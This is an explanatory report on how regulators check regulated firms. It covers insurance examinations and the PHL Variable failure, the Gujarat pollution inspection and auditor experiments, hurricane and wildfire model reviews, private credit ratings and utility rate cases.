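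Accreditation matters because of a rule in the model examination law. A state can generally accept another state's examination in place of its own only if the other state's department is accredited or an accredited department supervised the work. If a department lost accreditation, every other state where its domestic insurers do business could examine them, and the insurers would complain to the governor.

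Reviewers can check whether a department examined its insurers on time, had qualified staff and followed up on warnings. They have a harder time telling whether it made the right decision about a particular insurer, especially one that hasn't failed yet. The regulators who vote on a state's accreditation also know that their own states will be reviewed.

Many insurers belong to groups, which can have companies in several states. One department, usually that of the state where the group's largest insurer has its legal home, acts as the *lead state*. It analyzes the group as a whole, coordinates examinations and shares what it learns with the other departments, which can then concentrate on their own companies. This also makes it harder for a group to show each regulator only the healthy part of the business, but the arrangement works only if the lead state has enough staff to understand the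 whole group.

As a further check on large insurers that seem to be in trouble, experienced regulators from several states meet privately with NAIC analysts and ask the home state's regulator what it is doing about the company. They cannot take over the insurer, but a commissioner who has been lenient with an important local employer has to explain this to colleagues whose residents would also lose money if the company failed.

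### PHL Variable

The system caught one failure in Connecticut very late. PHL Variable Insurance Company sold a large block of life insurance policies between 2004 and 2007, many of them to people over 70 for millions of dollars each. Investors ended up owning many of the policies. They paid in less than PHL had expected when it set its prices, and claims far exceeded premiums as the insured people reached their late 80s and 90s, according to *A decade in decline* (Hilton 2026), an article in the trade publication InsuranceNewsNet. Low interest rates and poor investments made things worse.

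Nassau, an insurance group backed by the private equity firm Golden Gate Capital, bought PHL's parent company for about $217 million and put in more than $200 million. In June 2019 the rating agency S&P cut PHL's rating to CCC+, deep in its range for risky companies, and PHL stopped selling policies that year. In late 2021 Nassau separated from PHL, which moved to another Golden Gate subsidiary. The Connecticut Insurance Department placed PHL under supervision in March 2023 and asked Golden Gate for more capital, but the firm refused.

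On May 20, 2024, PHL entered rehabilitation, a court proceeding in which the commissioner takes control of an insurer and tries to repair it, according to the Connecticut Insurance Department's *PHL Variable Insurance Company Rehabilitation* page. Its deficit was about $900 million. Araullo's *Policyholders face $120 million in losses as PHL Variable slides into liquidation* reports that the final accounts for 2024 showed a shortfall of $2.2 billion. At the end of 2025, the department gave up on rehabilitation because it could not find a buyer on terms that would leave policyholders better off than liquidation. Mealey's' *PHL Audit Shows $6B In Liabilities, $2.3B Negative Surplus Amid Rehabilitation* (2026) reports that PHL and its subsidiaries had liabilities of $6.05 billion and capital of minus $2.294 billion. Liquidation will probably come in 2027, according to Hartford Business Journal's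 *PHL Variable liquidation now expected in 2027*.

Under the risk-based capital rules, a commissioner must normally take over an insurer once its ratio falls below 70 percent, a point at which it still has some capital. PHL's capital was far below zero when Connecticut took control. One possible reason for the delay is that the state had allowed "permitted practices," exceptions to the standard accounting rules. NAIC doesn't let a state change the capital formula for one insurer, but an accounting exception can change the numbers that go into it. Bobby Samuelson, who edits a publication on life insurance products, told Hilton that these exceptions were normal for the industry but let the problem go "largely unnoticed and undiagnosed for years." Larry Rybka, who runs a financial services company, accused the department of waiving a test that would have shown PHL was running out of money.

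PHL had also passed risks to affiliated reinsurers, two in Connecticut and one in the Cayman Islands. The department told Hilton (2026, *Conn. Insurance Dept. answers questions on PHL Variable's $2.2B plight*) that it had reviewed and approved the transactions, but neither PHL's filings about them nor the department's analysis is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the analysts missed the weakness in these arrangements or saw it and accepted the risk.

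The examination schedule didn't help either. When PHL entered rehabilitation, the last completed examination covered its condition at the end of 2017, more than six years earlier and before the downgrade and the split from Nassau. The next examination, for the end of 2022, met the five-year requirement, but examiners had not finished it.

The department knew that PHL was weak. It told Hilton that PHL's problems had been visible in its credit ratings for well over a decade, and that the department had increased its oversight for several years before 2023. It also said that regulators have to balance early intervention against giving a company the chance to recover. Almost five years passed between the S&P downgrade and the takeover, and the delay came mostly in deciding how to respond to known problems. Any commissioner can be tempted to wait, and an elected one perhaps more so, because a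 takeover immediately causes losses and bad publicity.

An earlier takeover would not have prevented the original mistake, since PHL sold the policies long before Nassau bought it. Samuelson also argued that if Connecticut had kept the two companies together, Nassau might have failed too. The increase from $900 million to $2.2 billion does not measure the cost of waiting, partly because regulators found PHL was in worse shape than they had thought, according to Bloomberg Law's *Golden Gate Insurer PHL Veers to Liquidation as Rehab Hopes Fade* (2026). But in the years before the takeover, PHL paid large claims in full with assets it also needed for later claims. The court limited some payments only in 2024.

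The losses extend beyond Connecticut. Hilton describes a couple in Alabama who had put retirement savings into a PHL product and depended on another state's insurance department to oversee the company. Guaranty associations, which other insurers fund, cover losses only up to a limit, which in Connecticut is $500,000 for life insurance death benefits. One company that holds two PHL policies worth $18 million has already paid more than $12 million in premiums. In September 2026 policyholders sued Golden Gate, accusing it of self-dealing and mismanagement, according to Claims Journal's *Golden Gate Sued Over Insurer's $2.2 Billion Capital Shortfall* (2026). The state has said it may also sue Golden Gate and Nassau. Nassau called the state's accusations "without merit."

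### Inspecting more often or choosing better

A department with money for more examinations could visit every insurer more often or send examiners where its analysts see trouble. No experiment has compared these options for insurers, but *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports one on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's pollution regulator can close a plant or have its electricity cut off, but it has too few qualified inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules require.

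The researchers worked with the regulator on 960 heavily polluting plants and randomly chose half of them for extra inspections, starting in August 2009. Each plant in this group was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments. That works out to about three a year. The regulator could not choose which of these plants got the extra visits, but it continued to choose its other inspections in both groups as before. The officials who decided punishments did not know which group a plant was in.

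The number of inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. In the final survey, about 60 percent of pollution readings were within the legal limits at plants that got neither extra inspections nor a reminder letter, which was also tested. Extra inspections alone raised that share by about 2.5 percentage points, an increase small enough to be due to chance, according to Duflo and colleagues' supplement. A separate test found a weakly significant effect.

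One explanation is that random visits found fewer of the worst polluters than the regulator's own visits did. When the regulator could choose, it concentrated on plants it suspected. Half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten. Duflo and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of the regulator's choices to data from the experiment. In the model, targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

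The factor of three is less certain than the small effect of the extra inspections, because it comes from a simulation rather than from randomly assigning plants to targeted or random inspections. But the regulator's records suggest why targeting would matter. Even when a plant's last reading was more than five times the limit, the regulator took no action at about 70 percent of the points where it could have acted. An inspection that finds a modest violation will change little if the plant expects no punishment.

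One bad plant can also take a lot of work. In one case in the records, inspectors visited four times in about nine months, and the regulator twice ordered the plant to close before it was satisfied with the changes. A regulator that spread its visits evenly across plants would have had trouble following up like this.

These results support the way insurance departments rank companies. The argument may be even stronger for insurance, since an unnecessary examination wastes far more time than an unnecessary factory visit. But Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were dirty, and that better monitoring would reduce pollution. Insurance analysts have much more data, though most of it comes from the insurers. A company that understates its reserves can look healthy and get a low priority, so a department that examined only the companies it suspected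 could miss it for years. Routine examinations give the department a chance to find such a company, and they show how often the department's ranking is wrong.

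## Reviewing companies' models with outside experts and auditors

Insurers set many of their prices with computer models, such as storm simulations and formulas that rank drivers by risk. A financial examiner who can trace a claim through a company's records usually cannot judge these models. Not every insurance department has an actuary on staff, and none has much reason to employ a meteorologist, so some states hire outside experts or share them. In other cases, regulators accept the judgment of a reviewer whom the company has chosen and paid, which costs the state less but creates an obvious conflict of interest.

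### Florida's hurricane commission

A hurricane model estimates what storms will cost an insurer in an average year. Past claims are a poor guide, because a town can go decades without a hurricane and then lose half its roofs. The model instead generates a large number of imaginary hurricanes, estimates the wind and damage at each insured building, and applies the terms of the policy. In its simplest form, the last step is

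*average yearly loss = sum over all storms of (yearly chance of the storm × insured damage)*

Suppose a house has a 1 percent yearly chance of a storm that does $100,000 of damage and a 4 percent chance of one that does $10,000. The average loss is $1,000 + $400 = $1,400 a year. If a modeler instead puts the chance of the large storm at 1.5 percent, the average rises 36 percent, to $1,900. A century of weather records may not be enough to tell which figure is right, and the companies that sell the models keep many of their assumptions secret.

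In 1995, Florida's legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to judge these models. One purpose stated in the statute, *Fla. Stat. 627.0628*, is "to resolve conflicts among actuarial professionals." The commission publishes its rules and procedures in the *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025).

The commission has 12 seats. Six go to people in particular posts, including the state's insurance consumer advocate, its emergency management director and an actuary who handles property rate filings at the insurance regulator. The state's chief financial officer appoints an actuary from a large insurer and four professors from state universities, in insurance finance, statistics, computer system design and meteorology. The governor appoints a structural engineer who is also a professor. On November 1, 2025, all five of the chief financial officer's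 seats were vacant, including those for statistics, computer system design and meteorology. The seven remaining members were just enough for a quorum.

The commission can work despite those gaps because it relies on a separate group of experts, the Professional Team. The team's 11 members are three meteorologists and two specialists each in statistics, computing, actuarial science and building damage. They work under contract to the State Board of Administration, the agency that houses the commission.

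**Written standards.** Models must meet 38 standards in six groups: general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability (how buildings respond to wind), actuarial and computing. One requires the vendor to compare the model's results with insurers' actual losses in past hurricanes. Others cover the modelers' qualifications, how code changes are tracked and the vendor's use of AI. Each standard lists what the vendor must disclose and what the team will inspect. Vendors also fill in the same forms, such as a table of expected losses by ZIP code, so the commission can compare models.

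A vendor that wanted a review under the 2025 standards had to notify the commission by November 1, 2026. The team reads each submission and lists "deficiencies" (missing, unclear or contradictory documentation) and "issues" (questions about whether the model is sound). The commission votes on both lists in January 2027. A vendor that misses the deadline for correcting deficiencies has to wait for the next revision of the standards.

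The review team visits vendors' premises from January to April 2027. Each vendor gets at least two months' notice and a letter describing what the team wants to see. The experts read code and data, question the person responsible for each component and watch the vendor run the model. The live run makes it harder for a vendor to adjust the model to produce attractive numbers for the forms. The vendor must also have available all the insurance claims data it has received or processed since its last submission, which makes it harder to show only the claims that fit.

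The team reports whether the model meets each standard, but it cannot tell the vendor how to fix a failure, so the experts never have to judge a fix they suggested. The vendor can correct the problem on the spot, request another visit, argue its case before the commission or withdraw.

**Trade secrets.** Competitors attend the commission's public meetings, so vendors refused to discuss their designs there. In 2005 the legislature exempted the models' trade secrets from Florida's open-records and open-meetings laws. Team members sign confidentiality agreements and, at the end of a visit, attest that they have deleted all secret material from their computers. The commission discusses secrets in a closed session, where members have no phones or laptops, and gives everyone's notes to the vendor afterward. If the vendor and the team disagree about whether a passage in the team's report is secret,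 staff seal the passage in an envelope and open it in the closed session. The commission votes only in public, and it publishes the final submission without the secrets. Outsiders can see how each member voted but not all of the evidence.

The commission votes by roll call on each group of standards between May and July 2027. Once it accepts a model, insurers can use the model in rate filings but may not adjust it. The commission accepted six models under its 2023 standards, five from companies and one that Florida universities developed for the state. It revised the standards annually until 2009 and has revised them every two years since.

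The state's hurricane fund, which reimburses insurers after large storms, pays for the commission's travel, expenses and staff support, and five of the fund's employees assist it. The reviews take little labor. A hurricane model from the data company Verisk was reviewed over five days, March 24–27 and April 3, 2025, according to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report* (2025). Vendors must print six copies of their presentations for the visit, so perhaps six people attend. That makes 30 person-days per model, so six models would take 180 person-days in each two-year cycle, less than one person's working year. Even if preparation, reports and meetings multiplied that several times, the total would be only a few full-time positions.

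Acceptance is a narrow judgment, because the commission defines an "accurate" model as one that meets its standards and says such a model cannot be expected to match known facts exactly. Two accepted models can therefore estimate different losses for the same house, and an insurer has reason to prefer the one that supports a higher price. The commission also concedes that general conflicts of interest are inherent in the expertise it needs. Members have to step aside only when they or a close associate stand to gain or lose directly from the vote.

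### California's wildfire models

California adopted rules for reviewing catastrophe models much later, in December 2024, as part of a plan to persuade insurers to keep selling homeowners' policies in the state. Insurance Journal's *California Department of Insurance Completes Final Review of Wildfire Model* (2025) called the first completed review a "dramatic change" in how the state sets property insurance rates.

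That review covered Verisk's wildfire model and took about five months, from February 20 to late July 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that by August 1 the department had also completed a review of a model from KCC, another vendor with a hurricane model accepted in Florida.

According to a notice from the California Department of Insurance (2025), an official called the Model Advisor first published a checklist for wildfire models, and the review then determined what information about the model insurers must make public when they apply for a rate based on it. Verisk (2025) said that consumer advocates took part and that the department held a public webinar.

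Florida's commission accepts or rejects a model against standards it adopted at least a year earlier, so the regulator doesn't have to reopen the same dispute with each insurer. California's determination formally settles what an insurer has to disclose, so more of the argument can continue in the rate application. This approach gives outsiders more information to work with than Florida's does.

California's determination lasts four years, compared with Florida's two-year cycle, but it lapses if the vendor makes a substantive change to the model. This condition protects the state against a vendor that wins approval for one model and sells another. It could also discourage useful updates, since an improvement might require another five-month review.

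### NAIC's shared reviewers

A few vendors supply most catastrophe models, so one review can serve many insurers. Pricing models are harder to review this way because large insurers often build their own. A car insurer's model might predict claims from the driver's age, the type of car and the distance driven. The insurer may file a version of it in dozens of states.

NAIC keeps a small team that reviews these models for any state that has signed an agreement with it. NAIC's *Increasing Speed to Market* (2022) lists six team members, five actuaries and an administrative assistant. One actuary specialized in health insurance, and one was also a behavioral data scientist.

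A manual from NAIC (2025) describes the procedure. A state regulator first searches a shared database to see whether the team or another state has already reviewed the model. If not, the regulator requests a review, and NAIC replies within two business days with a date by which it can finish. That date depends on how complex the model is and how well the insurer has documented it. The regulator can accept or decline the date.

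The team writes a technical report, checks that the insurer has documented the model well enough for someone to evaluate it, and points out areas that deserve the regulator's attention, according to an NAIC presentation (2023). The state still decides whether to approve the rates. This arrangement suits a department with one actuary, who can question an insurer about a few specific weaknesses without having to find them first. But the reviewers depend on the insurer's documents far more than Florida's team does. Only regulators can see the database, so a consumer group cannot check the quality of the reports.

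### The AI Systems Evaluation Tool

Insurers also use AI to handle claims, detect fraud and market policies, and most departments have no established way to examine these systems. In March 2026, 12 states began testing a set of questions that NAIC had drafted for this purpose, and the test was due to run until September. The states were California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026).

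The tool has four parts, and an examiner can stop after the first if an insurer makes little use of AI.

| Part | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|
| Exhibit A | How much it uses AI |
| Exhibit B | How it governs AI and manages the risks, as a narrative or a checklist |
| Exhibit C | Details of its high-risk AI systems |
| Exhibit D | Details of the data its models use |

States have used the questions in financial examinations, examinations of how insurers treat customers, desk analysis and general inquiries, according to a meeting summary from NAIC (2026). They also coordinated which companies to include.

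Insurers objected to the pilot before it started. *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) reported that regulators were going ahead although the tool needed further drafts. By June 2026 the participating regulators were comparing what they had learned and still planned to create a common way for companies to comment, according to slides from NAIC (2026). *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month* (2026), a post by the AI governance company Monitaur, said NAIC had renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement and would revise it in September and October.

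These accounts describe how the states ran the pilot and give no findings about insurers' AI. The main limit of the tool's design is that the insurer answers all four parts. An examiner can ask for evidence behind the answers, but the exhibits do not call for the examiner to run the AI system, whereas Florida's experts have a vendor run its hurricane model. A company that misclassifies a risky system as harmless in Exhibit A might never fill out Exhibit C.

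### Private credit ratings

Regulators also use judgments that someone else has already paid for. The capital formula for insurers requires them to hold more capital against risky bonds than against safe ones, so the bonds have to be graded. Credit analysts in NAIC's Securities Valuation Office grade some of them. For many others, NAIC automatically converts a rating agency's grade to its own scale.

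A growing share of these are *private letter ratings*, which the rating agency gives to the parties to the deal and does not publish. They made up 42 percent of the securities filings that NAIC reviewed in 2024 (8,229 of 19,443), up from 25 percent a year earlier, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). Small and mid-sized agencies issue more than 80 percent of the private ratings that insurers use.

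The NAIC looked at 109 securities that switched in 2023 from grades by its own analysts to private ratings. About 97 percent got a better grade, and the average improvement was 2.74 notches, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A-minus to A. A better grade can reduce the capital an insurer must hold against a security, even though the security is as risky as before.

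The comparison is weaker evidence of lenient rating than it looks, because the 109 securities are not a random sample. Suppose two honest graders often differ by a few notches, but neither is more generous on average. An insurer satisfied with NAIC's grade has no reason to seek another, while one that dislikes it may seek a second and keep it only if it is higher. Nearly every switch would then show an improvement. The result is a problem for regulators even if neither grader is lenient, because an insurer that can always pick the higher of two grades ends up with too little capital.

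The rating industry has disputed both the figures and the remedy. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that after the rating agency Fitch cited NAIC's figures in a report, a rival accused Fitch of poor diligence or worse. Fitch replied that studies from 2022 had reached similar conclusions and that it would update its report if NAIC released new information.

In August 2024 NAIC let its analysts challenge a rating they consider an unreasonable measure of risk. The analysts request documents, make their own assessment and discuss it with the insurer, which can bring in the borrower or the rating agency. NAIC can seek to set the rating aside only if it differs from the analysts' grade by at least three notches, according to a NAIC issue brief. The average gap of 2.74 notches is slightly below that threshold.

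The Structured Finance Association's *SFA Submits Response to NAIC on SVO’s Discretion Over NAIC Designations* asked NAIC to narrow the kinds of securities it would challenge, explain its grounds and let insurers speak directly to the senior committee that decides. These requests are reasonable from companies that might have to raise capital after an adverse decision, but each would take more of the analysts' time. *Private Credit*, from KBRA, an agency that issues many private ratings, offered what it called a "more balanced" account of the process and noted that NAIC had missed its planned January 2026 start. Minutes from later that year report that the power to challenge securities is now in operation (NAIC, 2026).

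### The auditor experiment in Gujarat

The credit rating dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows the right grade, but pollution is easier to measure. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when a regulator changes who hires and pays the auditor. They worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator while also running the inspection experiment described in the previous section.

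Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, samples the plant's air emissions and wastewater, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The written safeguards were strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

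The low prices suggested that many audits were made up. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors could only have made money by not taking the samples.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
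- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

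Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. A suspiciously high 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings.

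Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limits. The reform reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution where the reform applied, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

Plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

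The regulator's enforcement practices probably explain this pattern. Closure warnings and orders to cut off utilities made up less than 10 percent of its actions against plants slightly over the limit, but over 70 percent of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit. An honest report therefore exposed mainly the worst polluters to these measures.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Some of the timing suggests that the accuracy bonuses and back-checks helped. Reported pollution jumped at reformed plants when the bonuses began, and auditors working under the old system became more accurate after a recent back-check. Random assignment alone would probably have done little at a price of 24,000 rupees, because an honest auditor would have lost money. With extra pay alone, auditors might have kept the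 money without reporting more accurately.

Roughly 30 percent of plants in both groups filed no audit. The experiment lasted only two years, which may have been too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding. The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, but they describe these figures as tentative.

### Choosing, paying and checking the reviewer

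The table sets Florida's review and private credit ratings beside Gujarat's two systems.

| Review | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Who checks the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida hurricane models | The state | The state's hurricane fund | The commission, with a public vote |
| Private credit ratings | The borrower or investor | The borrower or investor | NAIC, which can act on gaps of three notches or more |
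| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, reformed system | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges, on 20 percent of readings |

Who chooses the reviewer probably matters more than where the money comes from. An honest auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract is in a weak position, and credit ratings show that letting companies choose their reviewers can skew the results even if every reviewer is honest. Insurance departments choose their contract examiners, though insurers pay them. A state could also charge companies a fixed fee, put the money in a common fund and assign the reviewers itself. Who chooses the auditors will affect how much regulators can trust the audits that Illinois requires of AI developers.

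The fee also has to cover the actual work. In Gujarat, the regulator could have doubted the audits from their price alone. An agency that accepts outside reviews can ask how many hours the reviewer spent and what they measured, and treat an implausibly low price as a warning.

Back-checks are a particularly good use of a small staff because each one tests the auditor as well as the plant. Suppose an auditor falsifies ten readings, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of a back-check. The chance that at least one is checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If the auditor would lose every client over one proven fabrication, checking a fifth of the readings can deter nearly as well as checking all of them. The reformed system needed only about 100 back-check visits a year for some 160 audited plants.

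This works only if a second person can measure the same thing and expect a similar result. Two samples taken from one chimney ten days apart should roughly agree. Florida's experts can't measure the next century's hurricanes, so they can only check a model's code, inputs and results for past storms. NAIC could use repeat measurement for credit ratings by having its analysts regrade a random sample of privately rated bonds. That would remove the selection problem in the 109 cases, but it would take years of defaults to show which grader was right.

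## Rate cases at utility commissions

A utility that wants to raise its prices generally has to win a *rate case*, which resembles a trial. The company presents its costs, and the commission's staff, consumer advocates and large customers can demand documents, question its witnesses and bring their own experts. The commission learns a lot because the company's opponents have a reason to look for weak points and the company has to answer them.

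### The revenue formula

The commission first decides how much the utility may collect in a year. The usual formula appears in *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a manual from NARUC, the national association of utility commissioners. In words, it is:

*revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × asset base)*

The asset base is the value of the utility's power lines, substations and other property after depreciation. The allowed return is the average of the interest rate the utility pays its lenders and the return its shareholders may earn, weighted by each group's share of the funding. Customers repay operating costs such as wages without a markup, so the utility's profit comes from the last term.

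Suppose a utility has $2 billion of assets, funded half by lenders at 5 percent interest and half by shareholders, who may earn 10 percent. The allowed return is 7.5 percent, or $150 million. If operating costs are $400 million, depreciation is $70 million and taxes are $60 million, the utility may collect $680 million.

If shareholders have $1 billion invested in a utility, half a percentage point on their return is worth $5 million a year, before counting the income tax that customers also cover. Spread over 500,000 customers, that is $10 each per year. The company can afford to hire several experts to defend the $5 million, but no household would hire one to save $10.

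The return on equity is also the hardest number to settle. A utility's loan contracts show what it pays in interest, but nobody can directly observe what return investors require to hold its shares. Many witnesses estimate it with the *capital asset pricing model*:

*return on equity = risk-free rate + beta × market premium*

The risk-free rate is usually the yield on US Treasury bonds. The market premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares in general, and beta measures how strongly this company's shares move with the market. Suppose Treasury bonds yield 4 percent. An expert for consumers might use a beta of 0.6 and a premium of 5 percent, which gives 7 percent. The utility's expert might use 0.9 and 7 percent, which gives 10.3 percent. For the utility above, this difference in assumptions is worth $33 million a year. Cawley and Kennard (2018), in a guide for the Pennsylvania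 commission, say that no single method is correct and that the commission has to use its judgment.

### From filing to order

**Filing.** Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Exhibit C*, an electric utility has to give its reasons for each increase, show how much revenue each major item requires and name the witnesses who will support the figures. The figures usually cover a "test year," a 12-month period that stands in for the years when the new prices will apply.

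The utility also bears the burden of proof. The Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Burden of proof* (2015) requires the utility to show that a proposed rate is "just and reasonable," and most states have a similar rule. Staff can therefore challenge the cost of a $40 million substation without proving that it was wasteful. If they raise a serious doubt that the company cannot answer, the commission can leave the cost out of the rate.

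In discovery, each party can send the others written questions and document requests, and the others must reply. Suppose the utility says it needs the substation because demand is growing. Staff can ask for the demand forecast, the contractors' bids and the papers the company's board saw before approving the project. If the board saw a forecast of much slower growth, a staff witness can put that forecast in the record. An analyst who read only the company's annual report would see only the $40 million. But the company generally doesn't have to volunteer documents nobody has asked for, so discovery works best for people who already know how a utility operates.

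The company can also question its opponents. When two utilities did so in a Kentucky case, the state Attorney General disclosed a budget of about $99,000 for an expert, shared with the cities of Louisville and Lexington.

**Testimony.** The commission's staff of engineers, accountants and economists file written testimony with their own figures. So do *intervenors*, who are parties other than the company and the staff, such as a consumer advocate or a group of factories. The company files a rebuttal, and witnesses can then face cross-examination under oath.

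Experts in rate cases seldom persuade each other, but commissioners still benefit because each side has to disclose the assumptions behind its number. In California's case on utility returns in 2026, Cal Advocates, the state office that represents customers, hired an expert to make a separate study of four large utilities. A witness for Southern California Edison read the testimony of six opposing experts and still considered the company's request for an 11.75 percent return reasonable.

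The parties can settle a rate case by agreeing on a result and asking the commission to approve it, which saves months of hearings. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) examines about 3,600 electricity and gas cases from 1980 to 2022. Returns on equity were about 0.3 percentage points lower in fully litigated cases than in settled ones, a difference worth $3 million a year for the utility in the example. This is only a correlation. An advocate may accept a higher return in exchange for cuts elsewhere, and commissions may be more willing to hold a full hearing when the company's case is weak.

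**Order.** Without a settlement, the commissioners decide each disputed point, sometimes after an administrative law judge has recommended an answer. The order can run to hundreds of pages (Joskow and Schmalensee, 2024, *Cost of Service Regulation of Electricity Distribution Services in the U.S.*). It has to rest on the evidence, since a court can overturn an arbitrary decision. The commission can also refuse to let the company recover money it has already spent. In 2023, Georgia's commission disallowed $3.3 billion of the cost of two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant.

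The average electric utility in Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's data asked for $90 million more a year and got $44 million. The $46 million gap may overstate what the hearings saved customers, because a company that expects a cut has reason to ask for too much. Commissions approved almost exactly the cost of debt that electric utilities requested (7.38 percent, against 7.43), but they made a much larger cut to the return on equity, which depends on judgment, from 13.16 to 12.28 percent.

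### What consumer advocates add

Thirty-three states set up public offices to represent utility customers between 1970 and 2003, according to *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy in the electric utility sector* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013). These offices are separate from the commissions. They receive all the evidence the utility files, bring their own witnesses and can appeal to the courts. In 2009 the average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million.

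Fremeth and colleagues describe a 2006 case in which Commonwealth Edison, an Illinois utility, asked for a return on equity of 11 percent. The commission's staff recommended 10.19 percent. The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer advocate, hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower figure. The commission didn't adopt that figure, but it commented on the value of the approach and set the return at 10.045 percent, below its staff's recommendation.

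To see whether such cases were typical, they analyzed 1,349 rate cases involving 186 electric utilities from 1980 to 2007, adjusting for interest rates, fuel costs, state politics and permanent differences between states. The allowed return on equity was about 0.45 percentage points lower when a state had an advocate. For the average utility, that came to 3.7 percent of operating income, or $7.9 million a year, several times the cost of an advocate's office. The saving for a household was only $6.12 a year. Households may have gained more, about $42 a year, because advocates got commissions to shift costs onto business customers. However, that estimate depends on three states that created advocates after 1990.

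The main estimate also has weaknesses. Of the 16 states that created an advocate after 1980, 12 did so between 1981 and 1984, so the estimate could reflect some other change in those years. States that wanted an advocate may also have wanted tougher commissioners. To check for this, Fremeth and colleagues used the presence of a state ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, to predict which states had advocates. This gave a larger reduction of 0.83 points. But states that create an ombudsman may favor consumers in other ways, so the problem remains. Advocates still seem likely to have some effect, because the commission has to respond to their evidence.

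Utilities also had fewer rate cases where they faced an advocate. In an average year about 28 percent of utilities had a rate case, and an advocate reduced the probability by 14 percentage points. Fremeth and colleagues suggest that companies control their costs better, or delay their requests, when they expect opposition. Customers gain from a delay if the utility's costs are rising, but they may lose if interest rates are falling, because the old allowed return stays in force.

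### Returns above the cost of capital

Commissions have let the gap between utilities' returns and Treasury yields widen considerably. In *Regulated equity returns*, Rode and Fischbeck (2019) examined 1,596 electric rate cases from 1980 to 2018. The allowed return on equity exceeded the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds by an average of 2.77 percentage points in 1980 and 6.68 in 2018.

Rode and Fischbeck found that the gap grew despite three changes since the early 1980s that should have narrowed it. Utilities had less debt for each dollar of equity, which makes their shares safer. The risk of their underlying business, measured by beta, had fallen. The market premium, which is the extra return investors demand for taking risks, had also fallen.

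Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimated how much of the return was excessive. In their central version of the pricing model, allowed returns were 2 to 5 percentage points above the cost of equity over recent decades. With assumptions more favorable to utilities, the gap is 0.5 to 2 points, but those assumptions also imply that utilities earned far too little in the 1980s and 1990s, which is hard to believe because investors kept financing them. American returns were also up to 4 points higher than those in the United Kingdom, where utilities still raised the money they needed.

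They estimate the excess cost to customers at about $7 billion a year, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion. More than four fifths of it came from electricity, where it equaled roughly 3 percent of private utilities' sales in 2019. Most of the excess is profit, and a smaller part comes from unnecessary building. If shareholders would accept a 7 percent return and the commission allows 10 percent, every extra $100 million of their money that the company invests earns them $3 million a year more than they require. The newer version of the study, *Rate of return regulation revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2026), links each additional percentage point of return to 2 to 4 percent more capital assets.

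Some of the gap comes from timing. Utilities usually choose when to file, so a company can request a higher return soon after interest rates rise and put off filing when they fall. Allowed returns rose faster than they fell, and the gap was 0.14 points larger for each extra year between cases. Commissioners also compare their decisions with those of neighboring states, which slows change, and they often round the return to a whole number. On $1 billion of equity, rounding 9.6 percent up to 10 costs customers $4 million a year.

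Defenders of the utilities dispute much of this. Aii's *Ratemaking for a Reliable Grid* (2026), a report from an infrastructure policy group, argues that setting returns too low would make borrowing more expensive and could delay construction, so customers might end up paying more. Aii also points out that a commission gives a utility only the opportunity to earn its allowed return. According to Aii's summary of its findings, the allowed return went up in only 20 of 69 electric cases since 2020.

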